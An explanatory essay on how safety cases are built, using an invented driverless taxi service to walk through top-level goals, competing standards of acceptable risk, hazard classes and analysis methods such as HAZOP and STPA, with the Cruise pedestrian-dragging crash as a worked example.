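# The safety case for an AI system: its goal, hazards, acceptance criteria, argument and audit

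## What a safety case is and what it contains

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular system will be safe enough when people use it for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for systems whose failure could kill people or do serious damage, such as oil platforms, railways, nuclear plants, military aircraft and, more recently, driverless cars. The developer or operator normally writes the case. A regulator, an independent assessor or the company's own management reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service.

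### The definition

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the safety of a system in "a given application in a given environment". This is the definition most often used for driverless cars, and it comes from UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes it when describing the method used at Waymo, the driverless taxi company. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) has the same definition, taken from an older British defence standard, Def Stan 00-056.

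A *structured argument* sets out each claim and the reasoning behind it, so that a reader can follow and challenge every step. Many engineers use a fixed format, such as Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *body of evidence* can include test results, analyses, operating history and expert judgement, and the Ministry of Defence does not expect it all to be in one place. A shorter document, the safety case report, summarises the argument and evidence, and people often call both the full case and the report "the safety case".

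The case has to be *comprehensible* because its reader is usually an outsider. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) calls an argument *valid* if its premises give enough confidence in its conclusion, and *sound* if the premises are also true. A case can therefore stay valid but stop being sound. For example, suppose a case has the premise that no trams run in the area, and the city then opens a tram line. The premise is now false, although the reasoning from it is still valid.

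In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Tim Kelly of the University of York explains that a *system* can be a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures. He takes "safe" to mean "acceptably safe", since nobody can achieve absolute safety. The closing words about application and environment are there because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use. Kelly gives the example of a house brick. Nobody could argue that it is safe without knowing what someone means to do with it.

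### From the North Sea to driverless cars

Britain introduced formal safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The Piper Alpha disaster did more than any other event to spread the practice. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of the North Sea platform, operated by Occidental, set off fires that destroyed the installation and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry.

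Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains the government's statement on Cullen's report. Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of Occidental. Cullen criticized the system for putting too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety. He made 106 recommendations, and the main one moved the burden of proof to the operator, which would have to satisfy the regulator that its safety management was adequate, that it controlled the major hazards, and that people on board had a temporary refuge and a means of escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen also wanted operators to update the case regularly and after any significant change.

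Regulations followed in November 1992, and after 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found a positive effect on safety management and evidence of a substantial fall in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. However, the Executive was assessing its own regime, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the regulations. Nine of the 21 companies in its management survey acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while most of the others named Cullen's report as the influence. Managers generally supported the idea of a safety case, though many found the process too bureaucratic.

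Other industries also adopted safety cases. Britain's railways came under safety case regulations in 1994. By 2003 Kelly could list structured safety arguments for the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce engine controls and Swedish air traffic control. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the Ministry of Defence revised its main safety standard in January 2005. The standard had prescribed particular processes, but the revision required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases instead. The change offered flexibility, which matters most where a technology is too new for good detailed rules to exist.

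Driverless cars were in that position when UL 4600 appeared in April 2020. The standard is 281 pages long, but Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* warned readers that it "is not a test". It is more like a list of contents, with topics that include risk analysis, the design process, testing, software tools, data integrity and how people other than drivers interact with the vehicle. Its headings contain long lists of prompts, which Wagner and Carlan liken to the question "Have you considered this?". Its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), stated that it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The scope note to the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says design teams are expected to add to them. It also generally uses the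 word "item" instead of "system" or "product", because safety may depend on infrastructure, services and support processes that people might not normally count as part of a system such as a vehicle.

### Checklists, test reports and certificates

A team can work through every prompt in UL 4600 and still have no safety case, because a safety case requires the team to reason for itself about why the system is safe. Kelly observes that a set of prescriptive requirements expresses a third party's safety argument. Whoever wrote the rules judged that meeting them would make the system safe to some degree, and an engineer who ticks them off relies on that judgement. This is reasonable for a familiar machine, but the rule-writer may never have thought about how a new one fails.

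Test reports leave a different gap. An engineer may report that a car handled 9,997 of 10,000 simulated junctions correctly, but the reader still does not know whether those junctions resemble the ones in the city, or whether three failures are too many. Whoever writes a safety case has to answer both questions to explain why the evidence is enough. Kelly calls evidence without argument "unexplained", and considers it a common failing, based on his own reviews and conversations with practitioners rather than a count. He describes cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and so little connecting them to the safety objectives that readers had to guess at the argument. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), from the driverless-truck developer Aurora, calls evidence without a claim trivia and a claim without evidence baseless.

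A certificate gives the reader a verdict without the reasons for it. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessment report states how far a developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal what is in the safety case. Because the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, even full conformity does not establish how safe the vehicle is.

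Kelly notes that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm, although leaking fuel could reach very hot pipes in the fuselage. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the review of a fatal Nimrod fire, recalled that the ministry outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5 and received "a large amount of paper". Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for exercises of this kind, which only confirm what their authors already believed. Beuse and Lieu argue that governments should not make safety cases compulsory, because companies would then write them to satisfy an inspector. Aurora has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The offshore record supports it partially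 at most, since managers there complained about paperwork under a compulsory regime but also credited that regime with better decisions.

### Safety framework and safety case

A developer's safety framework is the set of principles, test methods and decision rules it uses to judge safety. Waymo used one internally for years and published an outline of it in 2020; its formal safety case came later. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) explains how the two fit together. Waymo's staff apply the framework to each release candidate. They use the safety case first to document and explain the framework, and then to test rigorously whether its methods are valid and whether people carry them out properly.

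Both the framework and the safety case are needed. Suppose a framework allows a release only if the software passes a set of simulated near-collisions. The safety case must include the reasons for choosing these scenarios and this pass mark, and an account of how closely the simulator matches the road. If the scenarios included no cyclists, every release could follow the rule without being tested on near-collisions with cyclists.

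A company may not challenge its own methods hard enough. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and that authors can assemble them after the fact to make a system look good. They offered publishing the method as a partial remedy. But the 2023 paper presents methods without results, and the 2025 paper leaves out targets and benchmarks, so outsiders can judge from them whether Waymo's methods are sensible but cannot check its results.

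Aurora's similarly named "Safety Case Framework" is a template for arguments, whereas Waymo's framework is a way of testing vehicles and making decisions. Aurora's is a master list of claims from which staff select those that apply to a particular operation. If a human operator is on board, they include claims about hiring and training. If not, they replace those with a claim that the vehicle can reach a state of minimum risk by itself after a fault.

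### Terms of risk and an invented taxi service

Most of the risk vocabulary comes from international road-vehicle standards, and an invented example makes it easier to follow. In the example, a company wants to run 100 driverless taxis in one city. The cars would average 50,000 miles a year each, or 5 million miles in total.

Each taxi has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which that system is designed to work. For the taxi service, these are city streets with speed limits up to 40 miles an hour, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. A release is a fixed configuration of software and hardware proposed for a specified use, place and scale. If the company rewrites the software, adds a motorway or doubles the fleet, it must justify the result as a new release.

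That definition includes scale because a company with more vehicles has to be ready for more mishaps, even if the risk per mile is the same. A mishap that happens once in a million miles would happen to any one taxi about once in 20 years, but to the fleet about five times a year.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm usually means injury, death or damage to property. A taxi that drives too close to cyclists presents a hazard. Most of the time no one is hurt, but a cyclist may swerve around a pothole and be hit. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the company programs its taxis to slow down and leave a wider gap, the risk falls, and the remaining risk is called the residual risk. Because the residual risk will not be zero, the road-vehicle standards define safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk.

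### The contents of a full case

No single layout is compulsory. Koopman notes that UL 4600 contains criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what one looks like, and Kelly's list of typical headings differs from the Ministry of Defence's list of minimum evidence. A full case for a system such as the taxi service needs nine parts, though their names vary.

| Part | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
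|---|---|---|
| System and context | The vehicle, software version, support operations, operational design domain, location and fleet size | Nobody can tell which system, or which conditions, the argument covers |
| Top-level goal | The single claim that everything else must support | Each reader applies a private idea of "safe" |
| Hazards | The potential sources of harm and their causes | A danger that nobody listed receives no safety measure and no test |
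| Acceptance criteria | The conditions that represent an acceptable level of risk | The team can look at any result and then declare it good enough |
| Argument | The reasoning that connects the evidence to the goal | Readers must guess why the results imply safety |
| Evidence | Tests, analyses, simulations, road data and records of how staff did the work | The claims are bare assertions |
| Stated limits | Assumptions, exclusions, open questions and restrictions on use | Operators exceed limits that they never knew about |
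| Audit record | Who reviewed the case, what they found and what the developer did about it | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone but the authors looked for mistakes |
| Monitoring plan | What the company will measure after launch, and what it will do if a measurement is bad | The case goes out of date and nobody notices |

The Ministry of Defence wants the length of a safety case to be in proportion to the complexity of the system and the risk involved, and a few pages may be enough for a simple system.

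Evidence and monitoring both consist largely of measurements, but Wagner and Carlan distinguish them by purpose. Engineers generally collect evidence before an assessment, to support a claim. After launch, they watch safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, to find out whether a claim may have become false. A serious violation could lead the company to take the whole fleet off the road while it looks for the cause.

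Stated limits take work to put into practice. When a project goes ahead with restrictions on use, the Ministry of Defence asks the responsible official how the people concerned will learn of them, who will enforce them, and whether they could create new hazards or interact badly with one another. The taxi company's exclusion of snow is one such restriction. Someone has to watch the forecast and have the authority to call the cars in, and the cars need somewhere to go. If all 100 stopped where they were when snow began, they could block ambulances and snowploughs across the city.

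## The top-level goal: what "safe enough" is taken to mean

Everything else in a safety case has to support the top-level goal, so the wording of that goal determines what the engineers must prove. A complete goal specifies the system, its use, its setting, its scale and the standard of safety it must meet.

### Writing the claim

For the taxi service, the goal could read:

> The taxi service, using software release 1 and up to 100 cars, poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or anyone else when it carries the public on the city's streets with speed limits up to 40 miles an hour, day or night, in dry weather or rain but not snow, for up to 5 million miles a year.

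The claim covers the whole service, not just the car or its software. Waymo made the same choice. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's safety case covers dispatching, rider support, roadside help and the remote staff who advise the cars, because the company runs a whole fleet and can assess it thoroughly only at that level.

The setting should be a real place. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport on low-speed vehicles, recommends that developers name the actual routes or areas. Under this recommendation, a company that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not win approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

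The top-level goal should specify the scale of deployment because some failures appear only in large fleets. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before moving. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that the requests came faster than the staff could clear them, so cars stood at junctions. Nobody was hurt, but a claim about a single car's risk per mile would not have covered this failure.

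Suppose the taxi company had written "Our self-driving technology is safe" instead. The team looking for hazards could study the driving software and ignore the remote staff, because the claim covers only the technology. The test team could do its test driving on quiet suburban roads at noon. An analyst could compare the crash rate with a national average that includes drunk drivers and icy country roads. All of them might do honest work that supports the claim as written, but the city would still know very little about how safe 100 taxis would be on its own streets on a wet Friday night.

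### Standards of safety and who judges them

The hardest words in the goal are "no unreasonable risk". Other developers and governments put different standards in their place.

| Standard | What the developer must show | Who decides whether it is met |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context | In the US, the developer before launch and the federal regulator afterwards, through recalls |
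| Acceptably safe (Aurora) | Whatever the developer's own subclaims require | The developer |
| Significantly safer than a human driver (Zoox) | A predicted rate of harm well below a human benchmark | The developer, which also sets the benchmark and the margin |
| Positive risk balance | Less total harm than human driving would cause | The licensing authority, or the developer where no licence is necessary |
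| Careful and competent driver | Driving at least as safe as that of an attentive, capable person who follows the rules | In Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport |
| As low as reasonably practicable | No further safety measure is available at a proportionate cost | The operator first, then the regulator and, in a dispute, a court |

ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard, defines unreasonable risk in terms of "valid societal moral concepts", but it does not specify who decides what those concepts are. Favarò and colleagues note that US law requires vehicles on public roads to be free of unreasonable risk. However, no US regulator approves a car before its release, and there is no federal performance standard for automated driving. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves when their cars are ready, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out. Senate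 testimony published by Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre, concluded that the best available proxy for a driverless car's safety is the trustworthiness of the company behind it.

After launch, a regulator can order a recall, but recalls deal with specific defects. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, yet there might be no single defect to justify a recall. Koopman concludes that the standard, as regulators apply it, sets a useful minimum but does not ensure that roads become safer.

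Aurora's top-level claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The meaning of "acceptably" comes from the subclaims, which cover normal driving, faults, foreseeable misuse, continuous improvement and the company's trustworthiness. Beuse and Lieu regard the developer's freedom to choose its claim as a strength of the method, provided that evidence backs the claim, but this freedom also allows a developer to choose an easy one.

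Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, published its framework in August 2026. The framework, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, sets the target of being "significantly safer" than a human driver. Zoox builds its human benchmark from US crash data and adjusts it for the speeds of the roads its cars use. But The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox never defines how much safer counts as significant or gives the figure its fleet currently achieves. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the target is, even though they can examine the method.

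Positive risk balance requires a net reduction in harm compared with human driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which said in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles could not be justified without such a reduction. Whether a fleet meets this criterion depends heavily on which human driving it is compared with. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a company could beat the state average by keeping to the safer ones. Differences in equipment can also skew the comparison. If every driverless car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars do not, the fleet may look safer than human drivers even though the software drives worse than a person would in the same car.

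Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average human driver. Respondents agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The commissions recommended leaving the choice to a minister, who would answer to Parliament for it.

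In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft Statement of Safety Principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the vehicle's design limits. The department argues that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one that developers could measure, and because extra requirements would delay the benefits. The draft sets no numerical target, partly because Britain's early fleets will be too small to test one.

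Instead, the department would judge how a vehicle behaves, on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible but unproven, especially since the department expects automated vehicles to introduce some risks that human drivers do not. The transport technology body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

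Governments can also combine standards. In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted global rules that require manufacturers to show both that a system poses no unreasonable risk and that it drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

"As low as reasonably practicable" is the usual British test in older industries such as offshore oil. An operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The test does not depend on a comparison with human drivers. Suppose the taxis already injure fewer people than human drivers would, and a cheap sensor would prevent more injuries. The company could leave the sensor out under positive risk balance but would have to fit it under this test.

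### Whether beating the average driver is enough

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a Santa Monica elementary school. The child suffered minor injuries. Supporters of the company argued that a human driver would have braked later and hit the child harder. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) accepts that this is almost certainly true, but asks whether a careful driver would have been going so fast, given the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children in view. Whether the collision counts as a success or a failure can therefore depend on whether the taxi is compared with an average driver or a professional one.

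The average driver is an easy standard to beat in some respects. Slides by Koopman (2023) list alcohol as a factor in 28% of fatal US crashes, speeding in 26% and distraction in 9%, with some overlap. A computer does not drink or look at a phone, so it could beat the average driver while driving worse than a sober, attentive person.

An average can also hide a transfer of harm from one group to another. At the US injury rate in those slides, human drivers would injure only about four people over the taxi service's 5 million miles a year, so a larger hypothetical fleet makes a clearer example. Its 2,400 cars drive 120 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would injure about 100 people. The driverless cars reduce the total to 60, but they injure more pedestrians than human drivers would.

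| Injuries a year | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrians | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

If the injuries are equally severe, the fleet has a positive risk balance, with 40% fewer people hurt, but it has doubled the risk to pedestrians, many of whom may never ride in it. Under the sixth British draft principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This fleet would probably breach that principle. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, cited by Koopman and Widen, sets a stricter standard, under which no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

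There is also a serious argument for allowing this fleet. Banning it would prevent ten pedestrian injuries a year but lead to 50 more injuries among other people, who matter just as much. The choice is easier if the company can fix the problem. If slowing down near crossings brought pedestrian injuries back to 10 without hurting anyone else, the total would fall to 50, and everyone would be at least as safe as before. A standard based only on the average would not require this change, because the fleet had already passed at 60.

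Koopman makes the point by imagining a more extreme case, in which annual US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman does not expect this to happen. The example shows that the total number of deaths cannot be the only thing that matters, but it does not settle how much redistribution is tolerable in a milder case.

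Koopman and Widen also object that an average can excuse negligence. A good record over the previous 40 years does not excuse a human driver in court for running a red light and killing someone, and they see no reason to treat a computer driver differently. Koopman therefore proposes several conditions that a fleet must meet together, including no more overall harm than comparable human driving, no substantial transfer of risk to an identifiable group, good defensive driving and no unjustified breaches of road rules. Doing very well on one condition would not make up for failing another. Once a fleet met them all, Koopman would not delay its deployment for further improvement.

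### The cost of waiting

Koopman's case in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* rests partly on a prediction that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Slotkin agrees that people think this way but considers it a harmful mistake. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. Meanwhile, about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers. Koopman and Widen credit a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves with popularising the view that autonomous cars should go into service as soon as they are even 10% safer than human drivers.

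Changing Lanes takes the harm caused by delay seriously, but replies that the argument would justify any system that beat the average, however badly it behaved around children. A fleet that met a higher standard would take just as many drunk drivers off the road, though later.

The length of the delay matters. Suppose the company in the pedestrian example needs six months to teach its cars to slow down near crossings. If it waits, human drivers injure 50 people in that time. If it launches at once, its cars injure 30, but ten of them are pedestrians, compared with five under human drivers. Launching at once gives the lowest total if the company then fixes the problem. If it never does, waiting would have been better after about two years of service, because the improved cars would injure ten fewer people a year. Those who favour early launch are relying on the company to keep improving its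 cars after launch, when it is under less pressure to do so, and are asking pedestrians to bear the extra risk in the meantime.

The taxi company can keep "no unreasonable risk" in its goal if it also defines "unreasonable", which it does by adding three conditions. The service must injure no more people than careful and competent drivers would on the same streets. It must not expose any group of road users to more risk than human drivers do now. And the company must take any further safety measure whose cost is proportionate to its benefit. Under these conditions, a fleet that reduced total injuries but doubled pedestrian injuries could not launch until the company had solved that problem, even though more people would be hurt during the delay.

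## Hazards: how they are sorted, found and traced to harm

The taxi company has defined unreasonable risk and now has to work out where the risk could come from. It does this by dividing the top-level goal by hazard, with a separate claim in the safety case for each one. Engineers cannot test "no unreasonable risk" on a track, so they need narrower claims that they can test there, such as that a taxi will stop for a dummy that slides out from behind a van. A hospital can divide its goal in the same way, with a missed tumour as one hazard, and an AI company can treat a model's dangerous capabilities as hazards.

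### Three classes of hazard

Favarò and colleagues sort Waymo's hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its computers, such as a possible blind spot due to the type and position of the sensors. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from the other parts of running a fleet, including remote staff, maintenance and depots. Their examples are improperly secured cargo and an intruder getting into the car.

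The classes overlap, since a blind spot can cause a car to pass too close to a cyclist. Waymo keeps the classes because they help it divide the work among its teams, and it sets acceptance criteria for each class. The overlap does little damage if two teams list the same hazard, but a hazard may go unlisted if each team assumes that the other has listed it.

A safety measure can belong to a different class from the hazard it addresses. The taxi company could deal with a blind spot by adding a sensor, programming the cars to slow down where their view is poor, or keeping them off certain streets.

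Zoox divides its risks in nearly the same way, into driving software, vehicle and operations. HORIBA MIRA instead sorts hazards by the harm they do. Its list covers collisions, as well as passengers hurt by hard braking, moving doors, fire, electric shock, a medical emergency or an assault on board. This list would be harder to divide among engineering teams, but it accounts for the ways passengers can be hurt without a crash. The taxi company could use Waymo's classes to assign the work and HORIBA MIRA's list to look for gaps.

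### From hazard to harm

Favarò and colleagues describe a causal chain that has to run to its end before a hazard hurts anyone. Here is how it could run when a taxi overtakes a cyclist:

1. **Triggering condition.** The cyclist is towing an unusually wide trailer.
2. **Hazardous behaviour.** The software underestimates the trailer's width, and the taxi passes two feet away from it.
3. **Exposure.** The cyclist swerves around a pothole at that moment. On a smooth road, the taxi would have gone by without touching anyone.
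4. **Failure to control the event.** The cyclist has no time to swerve back, and the taxi has no time to brake or move over.
5. **Harm.** The taxi hits the trailer and the cyclist falls.

Engineers can break the chain by training the software on trailers, making the taxis leave a wider gap for every cyclist, or improving the emergency steering. The wider gap is probably the best of these, because it also helps with triggering conditions that nobody has thought of.

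The fourth step is awkward for driverless cars. ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. In an ordinary car that usually means the driver, but in a driverless taxi only the passengers and people outside could react. Favarò and colleagues note that controllability assessments do not yet include the vehicle's own ability to avoid harm, and that experts are still discussing whether they should.

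### Malfunctions, shortcomings and attacks

Three standards cover different causes of hazardous behaviour. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that goes dark. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system works as intended but is not good enough for the situation, as when software has never learned to recognise a wide trailer. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks.

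The standards do not match Waymo's classes one to one, because any of the three causes can produce a hazard in any class, as these examples from the taxi service show.

| Class | Malfunction (ISO 26262) | Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Attack (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | The only camera on the kerb side fails | Every sensor works, but none covers the ground beside the front wheels | A hacker disables a camera through an unprotected maintenance port |
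| Behavioural | A faulty steering sensor makes the taxi drift towards a cyclist | The software misjudges the width of a trailer | A false location signal moves the taxi out of its lane |
| In-service operational | A door lock fails and a stranger gets in | The remote assistant's screen shows too little of the junction | A thief unlocks a taxi with a stolen staff password |

A company that used ISO 26262 only for its hardware and ISO 21448 only for its driving software would therefore leave most of this table empty.

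### Ways of finding hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method dating from the 1960s, a team takes each function of the system and uses a list of guide words to think of ways it could go wrong. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses a similar method for an automated vehicle in a depot. It identified eight hazards using the guide words "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". Applied to the taxi's brakes, these guide words give four possible failures: the taxi does not brake, it brakes so hard that passengers fall forward, it brakes too gently, or its brakes cut in and out.

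The depot analysts then rated each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, as ISO 26262 requires. They considered speeds below 10 miles an hour separately from speeds of 10 to 25, and areas open to pedestrians separately from restricted ones, because the same brake fault might only dent a bumper in an empty yard but kill someone on a busy street.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out what would happen next. In a fault tree, they start with an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Both methods suit brakes and wiring, but they can miss dangers that arise when nothing has broken.

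System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant for those dangers. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it at the wrong time, and then look for what might cause that. Suppose a driverless taxi requests approval from a remote assistant to cross a junction. The video reaches the assistant three seconds late and shows an empty crossing, so the assistant approves just as a pedestrian steps out. The car, the video link and the assistant have all done what the designers expected. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists delayed information, unclear instructions and a mistaken idea of what the machine is doing among the problems that STPA analysts look for around human operators.

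*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes a trial of STPA on a fully automated vehicle project at Continental, a car-parts maker. The team concluded that STPA was effective and efficient for deriving detailed safety constraints, though it was assessing its own trial on a single project. Zoox uses STPA alongside FMEA and fault trees, including for the tools its remote staff use.

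*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends going through the machine's decisions one by one. For each decision, analysts make a table that combines the real state of the world, the state the software has registered, and every action the machine could take. One example is a car at a roundabout. The table includes the obvious danger, that the car enters when a cyclist is there. It also includes the car stopping for a cyclist who does not exist, in which case the driver behind may run into it.

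Field data can reveal hazards that these exercises did not. Waymo (2020) collects safety concerns from employees, riders, the public and suppliers, as well as data from its cars. HORIBA MIRA recommends recording failures that happened to cause no harm. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the company can learn about the fault without anyone getting hurt.

### A complete entry: the pedestrian behind the van

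The taxi company's team is working through the decision "what speed to keep beside parked vehicles". In one row of the table, a pedestrian is behind a van, the software has detected nobody, and the taxi keeps going at 30 miles an hour.

Suppose the taxi starts braking half a second after the pedestrian appears, then slows at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the pedestrian steps out 40 feet ahead, a taxi going 30 mph will hit them at about 23 mph. At 20 mph, it will stop after about 34 feet, before reaching them. The team writes up the hazard as follows.

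| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazardous scenario | The taxi is driving past parked vehicles, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the taxi has not slowed down in advance |
| Class | Behavioural |
| Triggering condition | The van hides the pedestrian from all the sensors |
| Hazardous behaviour | The taxi passes the van too fast to stop for someone stepping out |
| Possible causes | Malfunction: a brake fault lengthens the stopping distance. Insufficiency: the software treats hidden space as empty. Attack: someone has altered the speed limits in the map |
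| Exposure | Frequent: the taxis pass parked vans on most trips, and people often cross between them |
| Control | Emergency braking; the pedestrian may jump back, but the company cannot rely on it |
| Harm | Serious or fatal injury to the pedestrian; minor injuries to passengers from hard braking |
| Measures | Slow to 20 miles an hour beside vehicles that hide the pavement; mount a sensor higher up; avoid school streets when classes end |
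| Residual risk | A pedestrian may step out too close for the taxi to stop, even from 20 miles an hour |
| Check after launch | How often taxis pass such vehicles at more than 20 miles an hour |

The residual risk is substantial. On the same assumptions, if a pedestrian stepped out 20 feet ahead, a taxi doing 20 miles an hour would still hit them at about 17. Without the measure, it would hit them at 30, because it would reach them before the brakes came on. The team has to decide whether 20 is slow enough, or whether the taxis should slow further on streets where many people cross.

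The measure also creates a hazard. Drivers behind may not expect a taxi to slow down on a road that looks clear, so the team adds an entry for rear-end collisions.

### The Cruise crash as a test of the list

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a street against the pedestrian signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her into the next lane, and its driver later fled. An empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull out of traffic with her still underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

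Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs this timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company in the best possible light, though they still contain plenty of criticism. The taxi had sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. The taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its path. After the impact, a side camera had her legs in view, but the software did not recognise them.

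Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the taxi moved again. The software was designed to either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classed this collision as a side impact and began to pull over. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiency.

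Cruise's engineers had written rules for what a car should do after a crash. Koopman suggests that they may have made the car pull over promptly because the public was angry about driverless cars blocking roads. If so, they had considered the danger of leaving the car where it stopped but paid too little attention to the danger of moving it.

Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a car hitting a pedestrian and throwing them into another lane is quite foreseeable. A hazard list also did not need to include the Nissan that first hit the pedestrian, because a cyclist who falls or a pedestrian who trips can end up beneath a car too. A team using a decision table would have to consider the case where a car has stopped after a collision with a person underneath, the software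 has not registered the person, and the car decides to pull over. This case is easier to see in hindsight, and a table for all of city driving would be enormous. But a car makes few decisions after a crash, so a team could have checked this part of the table thoroughly.

Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. Koopman recommends that no car move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath, and thinks a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption. The wait might have been very short in this case, because Cruise's remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then, the car was already moving.

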